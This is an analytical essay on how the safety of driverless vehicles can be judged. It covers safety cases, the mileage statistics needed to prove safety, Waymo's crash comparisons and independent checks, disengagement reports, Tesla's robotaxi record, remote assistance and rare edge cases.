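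### Who checks the argument

The obvious objection is that the company writes the claims, chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. It also loses money as long as the trucks need drivers. Even honest people in that position can go wrong by looking harder for evidence that the truck is safe than for evidence that it isn't.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed serious dangers. It concluded that this was largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Two outside companies and the defence ministry had all taken part, so involving several organisations is not enough to make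 a safety case sound.

In 2024 Aurora hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its safety management system, meaning how Aurora handles risks and concerns. The auditors spent two months reviewing documents and interviewing staff, including the chief executive, and concluded that Aurora went beyond industry guidance. The audit took place well before the driverless safety case was closed. It makes it more likely that an engineer who found a flaw in the brakes would be listened to, but it provides no direct evidence about the brakes themselves.

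Aurora also has an advisory board of outside experts, including a former head of the American road safety agency and a former Boeing safety pilot. They meet with the company every month and have ridden in its trucks, but the internal board makes the final decision to launch.

Publishing the framework is useful because critics can look for gaps in the general structure of Aurora's safety claims, and competitors can borrow what is good. But critics can't check whether the evidence supports each claim, because nobody outside Aurora can reanalyze its 2.7 million tests. The IDx-DR trial, by comparison, published counts that anyone can use to work out how the results would change if the system had done badly on the excluded patients.

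Waymo has the best crash record of any robotaxi company, yet it says its vehicles' safety should be judged by its safety case rather than its crash statistics. Its reasoning is hard to fault, because it has to decide whether to release new software before that software has a record. That is a strong reason to require a safety case, but it gives little reason to let the company judge its own. Outsiders can at least use Waymo's tens of millions of driverless miles to check whether its earlier judgements were right. Truck developers will need many more miles before anyone can check theirs in the same way.

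## Can miles driven prove safety?

The main argument against relying on mileage is that fatal crashes are rare, even with people driving. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety against that rate. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need between 12 and nearly 10,000 years, depending on what had to be proved.

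The shortest distance assumes that nobody dies. By the rule of three, showing a death rate no higher than the human one would take

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death, or 12.5 years for the imaginary fleet. This is a minimum, since cars that share the road with people will sooner or later be involved in a death.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If autonomous cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour.

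Proving a modest improvement is harder still. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a statistical test would have only an even chance of detecting the difference after 5 billion miles. Statisticians usually want this chance, called the test's power, to be at least 80%, which would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. For cars that are 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In the United States, it had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

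Kalra and Paddock were more optimistic about less severe events. Showing that autonomous cars match the human rate of reported injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury. But Kalra and Paddock firmly concluded that companies can't prove through test driving before release that their cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

### The same problem in software

Two papers from 1993 had already made a bleaker argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but the rule of three triples the time needed. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and multiplying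 the versions' failure rates together, because proving that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record should lead people to expect, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for $t$ hours without failing. On a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it will run for another $s$ hours is

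$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A year without failure therefore gives the observer only 50% confidence that the next year will also be free of failure. To be 99% confident, the observer would need a record of 99 years without failure.

The problem is much easier for cars than for aircraft. At 30 miles per hour, one death per 92 million miles is about one per 3 million hours, more than 300 times the rate aviation allows for a single catastrophic failure. Serious injuries are more frequent than deaths, and a large fleet can drive enough miles to study them.

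### Why a large improvement shows up sooner

If human drivers would have had 100 crashes over some distance, chance alone could easily move the count by 15 or 20. A machine that has 80 may just have been lucky, but one that has five is almost certainly better than the average driver. In Kalra and Paddock's formula, if $A$ is the true improvement, the test needs enough miles for human drivers to have had about

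$$6.2 \times \frac{1-A}{A^2}$$

crashes. The square in the denominator makes small improvements very expensive to prove:

| True improvement over human drivers | Crashes human drivers would have had | Miles needed, for deaths | Miles needed, for serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,350 | 215 billion | 11 billion |
| 20% | 124 | 11 billion | 590 million |
| 50% | 19 | 1.8 billion | 90 million |
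| 95% | 3 | 275 million | 14 million |

All four rows assume 95% confidence and at least 80% power. The last two use exact probabilities, because the formula is unreliable for such small counts. The last column uses Waymo's estimate that human drivers would have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles on the streets where it operates.

### Waymo's record

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, about the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to demonstrate its safety. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. That is 95% fewer, or 55 fewer crashes over the distance driven.

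Those two figures are enough to recover the counts. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had three. With three observed, the number to expect from a fleet this safe could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by 58 gives

$$\frac{0.6}{58} \approx 1\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{8.8}{58} \approx 15\%$$

of the human rate, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Even the lower end of that range is far above the 20% improvement that would have taken 590 million miles to prove.

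Some cities have much less data. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten.

For injuries of any severity, the counts are large enough that chance hardly matters. Waymo had about 183 crashes with an injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82% (with an interval of roughly 79% to 85%). The main doubt is whether the comparison with human drivers is fair.

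### Testing the comparison

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. It admits that the right correction may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for serious injuries, so any unreported ones make human drivers look safer than they are.

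A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. When two cars collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally there are about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate should be compared with the second figure, because Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes. Critics who use the first figure make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to the national rate.

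Crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones, and Waymo's cars aren't spread evenly across a city. In October 2024 the company began weighting the human benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). This is sensible, but it makes the benchmark depend heavily on one modelling choice. The resulting human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Even if the whole fleet were compared with the Phoenix rates, the lowest of the five cities, Waymo would still have 66% fewer injury crashes and about 89% fewer serious ones.

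Some differences remain uncorrected. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because it has no data on human mileage by time of day. None of its five cities gets much snow.

The count of three serious crashes is more open to doubt than the mileage. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and if it can't get the report in time, it marks the case "unknown". In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026), a Texas injury lawyer, found four Waymo incidents labelled serious, with hospital treatment, in federal reports covering June 2025 to July 2026. Some may fall outside Waymo's comparison, and police may have judged others less severe. If all four belonged in the count and were missing from it, the total would be seven, and the reduction would be smaller but still large, at 88% (interval 75% to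 95%).

#### Empty cars

Waymo's cars make many trips empty, on the way to a passenger or a depot, and a crash on those trips has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports from all American operators of driverless cars with a national sample of human crashes. About 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap.

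Jang's figures describe what happens after a crash, so they can't be subtracted from Waymo's crash rate. But as a rough test, if Waymo's injury crashes rose by the same proportion, a little over half, it would still have about 72% fewer than human drivers. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

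The reduction per mile also overstates the benefit per passenger mile, because robotaxis make empty trips, while a private car rarely drives anywhere without its owner. If, hypothetically, half of a robotaxi's miles were empty, each passenger mile would take two miles of driving, and an 82% reduction per mile would become 64% per passenger mile. That is still a large gain, but a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries needs the figure per passenger mile.

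#### Freeways and crashes without contact

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds, and a car that stops in the wrong place can be much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, since police records don't count untouched vehicles either. This applies the same rule to robotaxis and human drivers, but it would make robotaxis look safer than they are if their behaviour more often caused other people to hit each other. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's statistics would leave out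 such a crash even on a city street if nothing touched the Waymo.

#### Many versions of the software

The 271.3 million miles combine every version of the software since Waymo's driverless service began, so the safety record over those miles is an average. The current version could be less safe than that average or, more likely, safer.

In an earlier edition of the figures, which runs to December 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over about 171 million miles, a reduction of 92%. That also works out to three crashes, compared with 38 for human drivers. Over the next six months Waymo drove about 100 million more miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes, and its count didn't rise. Late police reports may partly explain this. For injuries of any severity, where the counts are larger, the reduction in those six months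 was about 82%, so there is no sign of a decline in safety.

At that pace Waymo drives nearly 4 million miles a week. If a new version is 95% safer than human drivers, it would take about a month of driving to prove that it causes fewer serious injuries. If it is only as safe as a human driver, it would cause about three serious crashes in that month. Proving that a new version causes fewer deaths would take well over a year, and by then Waymo would have replaced it. Evidence from mileage therefore comes too late to justify a release. A good average also does not rule out particular faults, and Waymo has recalled its software more than once.

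#### The average driver

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, not a sober one, because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. For serious injuries this may not matter much. At the least favourable end of the interval, Waymo has 15% as many serious crashes as the average driver, so sober drivers would have to be nearly seven times as safe as average to match it. That seems unlikely, though nobody has measured it.

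### What outsiders have found

Waymo chooses the methods, analyses the data and benefits from the result, but it has also done more than its competitors to let others check its work. It publishes its mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the files needed to repeat the calculation. A journal has also published its methods and results. The most recent paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo admits mistakes in its release notes, such as eight injury crashes that were wrongly labelled in one download.

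In June 2025 Waymo removed its comparison of police-reported crashes from the main page, though it kept the results in the downloads. It argued that California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

The best outside check uses roughly that measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published it in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles.

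Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. Across all crashes, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers.

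Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 136 Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they counted. Their method may even be biased against Waymo, because many people fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report. But the researchers had to rely on mileage and crash descriptions supplied by Waymo.

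Companies' crash descriptions can mislead readers about which vehicle struck the other. Jang used a language model to classify this from only the physical contact described. In 26 crashes, separate data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact data, and still found that in more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

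Waymo's own breakdown fits this pattern. Its vehicles had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. That improvement is much smaller, presumably because software can do little about an inattentive driver behind the car.

Insurance claims provide a check that relies less on crash reports. Waymo worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, on a study of liability claims, in which people seek compensation from the party they hold responsible. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. To check whether the benefit came from newer cars with modern safety equipment, the study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims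 and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

The study is useful because claims are a rough guide to who was responsible for a crash, which crash counts don't show. It isn't independent, since NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo helped write it. It also covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

This evidence covers only Waymo. Other American robotaxi companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, so IIHS says it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. Waymo's record doesn't show that a rival's vehicles are safe either, because they use different software. Aurora's nearly 440,000 driverless miles are too few to prove much about serious crashes of any kind.

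### Deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare death rates, and the arithmetic supports this. At the American rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. That rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and covers the whole country. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in two fatal crashes over that distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than double it.

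The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*, a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 miles per hour hit several vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and, according to Waymo, yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another driver hit the motorcyclist and fled (Boing Boing, 2025). Both crashes fall within the period Waymo's figures cover, so they are probably two of its three crashes with a serious injury or death.

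A third person died in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that, according to police, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane. According to Reyes, Waymo says its car had slowed to about 5 miles per hour when it touched him.

Nobody has officially found Waymo responsible for any of the three deaths, but Reyes also found no final ruling on fault in any of them. In all the early accounts, another driver or rider started the crash, though some of the details come from Waymo. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 major crashes and also attributed most of them to human error. The clearest exception was a crash in which a car's front wheel came off.

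More cases will follow as the fleet grows. In November 2026, a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries, and police opened an investigation (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

Each death in a crash involving a Waymo car raises the distance Waymo must drive to prove that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Deaths count regardless of blame because the human rate also includes every death. With no deaths, Waymo would have needed 275 million miles. With two, it needs about 580 million, and with three, about 710 million. At its early 2026 pace, it would reach 710 million miles in the second half of 2028 if nobody else dies in such a crash before then.

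## Do disengagement counts show readiness?

Serious crashes are too rare to reveal much about a new driving system, but test drivers take over fairly often. Until 2026, companies that tested automated cars on California's roads had to report these takeovers, called disengagements, to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) quotes the official definition, which counted a disengagement when the system detected a failure and switched off, or when safety required the driver to take control immediately. Companies also reported how far their cars had driven in automated mode, so anyone could work out the miles per disengagement.

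Claims Journal (2020) called these figures the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, which is probably why they became a league table. For 2018, Waymo came first and Apple last, according to Automotive Fleet. Waymo had improved from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000, as Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted. Cruise averaged 28,520 miles in 2020 and more than 60,000 in the second half of that year, according to The Robot Report. By 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was well ahead of Waymo in the figures Consumer Watchdog published:

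| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These reports covered only cars on testing permits. Waymo's driverless cars now drive more miles in a week than its test cars drove in the whole year.

### What the count is good for

Disengagements accumulate quickly. In 2018 Waymo's test cars had about 114 in 1.26 million miles. By the benchmark Waymo uses now, human drivers would have had about 0.25 serious crashes over the same distance. A year of disengagement counts was therefore enough to show that Waymo's improvement wasn't luck, while a year without a serious crash would have shown almost nothing. Disengagements also usually provide evidence before anyone gets hurt, because the driver steps in first.

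The trend in a company's own disengagement count can be informative if its routes, drivers and reporting rules stay much the same. If the count halves under those conditions, the software probably needs a driver to take over less often. Engineers can also learn from individual cases, because companies had to describe the circumstances of each one. From the 2020 reports on, the DMV published where each disengagement happened and whether the driver or the system had started it.

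### Why the league table misleads

The Robot Report pointed out that each company had to decide what counted as a disengagement. One might report every takeover near a cyclist, and another only those where a later review found real danger. The official descriptions also differ. The definition Crowe quotes covers failures and takeovers needed for safety, but according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

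The count also depends on the driver. A cautious driver takes over early and often, while one who has stopped paying attention may miss an error altogether, which lowers the count. A company can improve its ranking by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous, or by moving its cars to easier roads. Every takeover also counts the same, whether it saves a child's life or gets a slow car through a junction.

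Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. The first works in a busy city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. It has 100 disengagements, one of which prevented a crash. The second works in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to hold back. It has ten disengagements, four of which prevented a crash. The second company has ten times as many miles per disengagement, but without drivers its cars would crash four times as often, and on easier roads. (These figures are invented.)

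Disengagement counts don't show what share of disengagements prevented a crash, and nobody outside the companies knows that share. Where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 13 over the distance its test cars drove in 2025. If 7% of Waymo's 174 disengagements prevented an injury crash, then with nobody to take over, its test cars would have been about as dangerous as human drivers. The equivalent share is 23% for Zoox and about 0.25% for Nuro.

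Cruise's figures for 2020 were among the best of their time, and it lost its permit for driverless passenger service three years later.

### Replaying a takeover

Engineers can estimate the missing share with counterfactual simulation, which models what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. They replay the car's recording in a simulator up to the takeover, then leave the software in control for some seconds more. If the simulated car avoids a collision, the takeover was probably a precaution. If it hits something, they can estimate the speed and the likely injuries, so a scrape no longer counts the same as a fatal crash. They can also test new software on old takeovers before it goes on the road.

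The recording shows how other people responded to the test driver, but engineers have to guess how they would have responded to the software. The reaction time they assume can affect whether they conclude that the takeover prevented a crash. Suppose an automated car starts to pull out 10 metres ahead of another car that is travelling 11 miles per hour faster. The test driver stops it, but in the simulation it pulls out. If the driver behind brakes after one second, slowing by 4 metres per second each second, the cars miss each other by about two metres. If that driver takes a second and a half to brake, they collide at about 4 miles per hour.

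The simulator also has to reproduce what the sensors would have detected from positions the real car never reached. Engineers can check it against stretches of driving where nobody took over, but most of those are uneventful. The replays leave out errors that the driver didn't notice and that did no harm by luck. Counterfactual simulation is also a weak way to rank companies, because each would use its own simulator. Still, a company that removes its drivers without any such estimate is largely guessing about what those drivers prevented.

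### What California requires now

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in 2026, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Some commenters on the draft rules had asked for this narrower measure, arguing that the old one produced burdensome reports of routine events.

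The change should remove a lot of noise, but it may also remove important cases. Suppose a system misjudges a cyclist's speed even though none of its parts has failed. The definition Crowe quotes clearly covered a driver taking over to protect the cyclist. Under the new definition, someone has to decide whether a misjudgement is a malfunction, and the company has an interest in deciding that it isn't.

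The other new data may be more useful. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists hard braking, vehicle immobilisations, miles travelled and a wider range of collisions. Each company's reporting requirements depend on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Hard braking and immobilisations don't depend on a test driver's judgement, so companies can measure them in driverless cars too. If the DMV publishes the mileage, outsiders could begin to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

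### How Tesla removed its safety monitors

Tesla's most detailed safety figures describe supervised driving. Owners who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance software, have a major collision once every 5 million miles, compared with a US average of once every 699,000 miles, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. Tesla bases that average on a government sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Its comparison with manually driven Teslas is better because it measures both groups in the same way. But both comparisons measure the software and an attentive driver together. To predict how the cars would do alone, Tesla would have to show how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

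Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. It had reported 14 crashes by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Using estimated mileage, Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is rough because federal reports include bumps that people might never report. But the robotaxis also had monitors on board to prevent crashes.

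Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). Even if "notable" covered every injury crash, the true injury-crash rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as one in 127,000 miles, about twice the human rate where Waymo operates. Elluswamy also said that any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla. Also in July, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described a Tesla filing that was formally classed as a remote-operator collision. That collision doesn't fit Elluswamy's account unless the car still had a monitor on board.

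Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported Tesla's claim that it had reached that total by early September. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of the company, put the total at nearly 2 million miles, with 24 crashes, by the end of that month. Its article, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than mileage. But the driverless cars' crash rate appears to have fallen. They had nine crashes by the end of July, over what was probably about half a million miles, and 15 over the next million and a half. The rate therefore went from roughly one crash per 50,000 miles to one per 100,000, though chance could explain the difference.

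Crash counts can hide differences in severity, just as disengagement counts do. A September report marked "hospitalization" involved a car driving over a pothole at 29 miles per hour, after which a rider said they had sought medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, while both injury crashes happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver on board (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

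None of this reveals much about serious crashes, since human drivers would have had fewer than one over 2 million miles. Tesla has meanwhile kept expanding. In September, NHTSA said it was evaluating the Cybercab's introduction (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). In October, the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 of them, speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes connected with the petition. Waymo's robotaxis were still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla's that month (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

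On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether the total includes supervised miles. At least 8 million of the miles must have been either supervised or driven in about the last two months.

### Remote help as intervention

After the driver leaves the car, people still intervene from an office. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles get remote help. All seven declined to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility replied that such numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests wasn't material to judging its system.

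A raw count of help requests would indeed have many of the flaws of a disengagement count. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed without it, and they usually resolve the question before anyone answers. But Markey also asked how often human input changed the vehicle's plan, which would be much more informative, and the companies withheld that too. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That suggests progress with such obstacles, though the total number of interactions could still have risen.

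Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how much remote help its cars can get. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo told Markey that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend an average of less than 11 seconds on each mile driven, which rules out constant remote supervision. But if a typical request took 30 seconds, the agents could still handle one about every three miles, so the staffing figures don't show that help is rare.

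Remote staff's powers also differ from company to company. Aurora's staff can only advise, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training. As a last resort, Tesla lets its staff drive a car that has stopped or nearly stopped, at up to 10 miles per hour.

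Motorhead counted five crashes in which a remote Tesla employee was driving, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. SAE doesn't count remote driving as automated driving, yet Tesla recorded the automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

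Advice can also cause errors. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection might have contributed. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half its agents work. Such delays matter much less when a stationary car is waiting for an answer than they do in remote driving, and an agent can dangerously misread the scene even with a perfect connection.

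California's new reports on immobilised vehicles should include some of these interventions, because the DMV counts help from a remote driver as manual intervention. The reports won't cover Tesla's driverless service in Texas and Florida. Senator Edward J. Markey introduced a federal bill in January that would require companies to report unplanned stops and mileage across the country, according to his office.

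## Do rare situations outweigh a good average?

Records of takeovers, help requests and crashes cover only situations that a car has already encountered. They therefore leave out most of the long tail of rare situations, such as a ladder in the road, a loose horse or a police officer directing traffic by torchlight.

### Why fixing each failure may not be enough

Suppose 1,000 kinds of surprise can make an automated car do something dangerous, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once in 100,000 miles. A developer who tests for 10 million miles will meet about 100 surprises. The chance of meeting any particular kind at least once is

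$$1 - e^{-10/100} \approx 9.5\%$$

so those 100 surprises will cover about 95 kinds, with a few repeats. Even if the developer fixes all 95 perfectly, the other 905 remain, and the car still meets a dangerous surprise about once in 110,000 miles. Halving the original rate would take about 69 million miles of testing, and cutting it by nine-tenths would take 230 million.

The argument comes from Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagined two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. In the first, there are only 100 kinds of surprise, so a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds. The same testing reveals 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between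 surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Both cars start with the same average, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which case applies, such as how often the same kind of surprise repeats. If most surprises in the developer's records are the only one of their kind, most of the danger probably lies in kinds that haven't happened yet. In the example with 1,000 kinds, this would be true of about 90 of the 100 surprises, so a method called the Good–Turing estimate would correctly suggest that about 90% of the danger remains. A company can calculate this from its own logs, although it has to decide when two surprises count as the same kind.

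Early progress can also be misleading, because developers find the more common surprises first. If a car faces ten kinds of surprise that each occur once in a million miles, as well as the 1,000 rare ones, it meets a surprise every 50,000 miles. The first 10 million miles of testing reveals all ten, so the rate of surprises more than halves. The next 10 million miles lowers it by only about a tenth. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that having so many rare surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the cars and fixing the failures that occur.

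The calculation assumes that every kind of surprise needs its own fix, which is too pessimistic. A car that avoids anything solid in its path doesn't have to tell a sofa from a mattress, so one ability covers thousands of odd objects. Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers suggests that such general abilities prevent many crashes. But the calculation is also too optimistic, because it ignores fixes that fail or create new dangers.

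Surprises can also come from combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The car can only determine what to do by considering the person, the pole and the sign together.

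### Searching for what nobody has thought of

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones.

The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely:

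| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has tested these, and the car copes | The developer knows the car copes badly |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered these, but the car would cope | Nobody has considered these, and the car would cope badly |

Developers can reduce the known unsafe situations by improving the car or keeping it away from them, as Aurora does with icy roads. They can reduce the unknown unsafe ones only by discovering them. The grid is a sensible way to organise this work, but nobody can count the unknown unsafe situations. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that industry safety standards concentrate on specific, identified hazards, while a driverless car has to deal with an open world.

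One way to search is to build a scenario library, a collection of situations on which engineers test each new version of the software. The situations can come from crash records, ordinary driving and the engineers' imagination. A library is very good at catching old mistakes that return in a new version, but it can't include a situation that nobody has recorded or imagined. Aurora's replays of human crashes had the same weakness.

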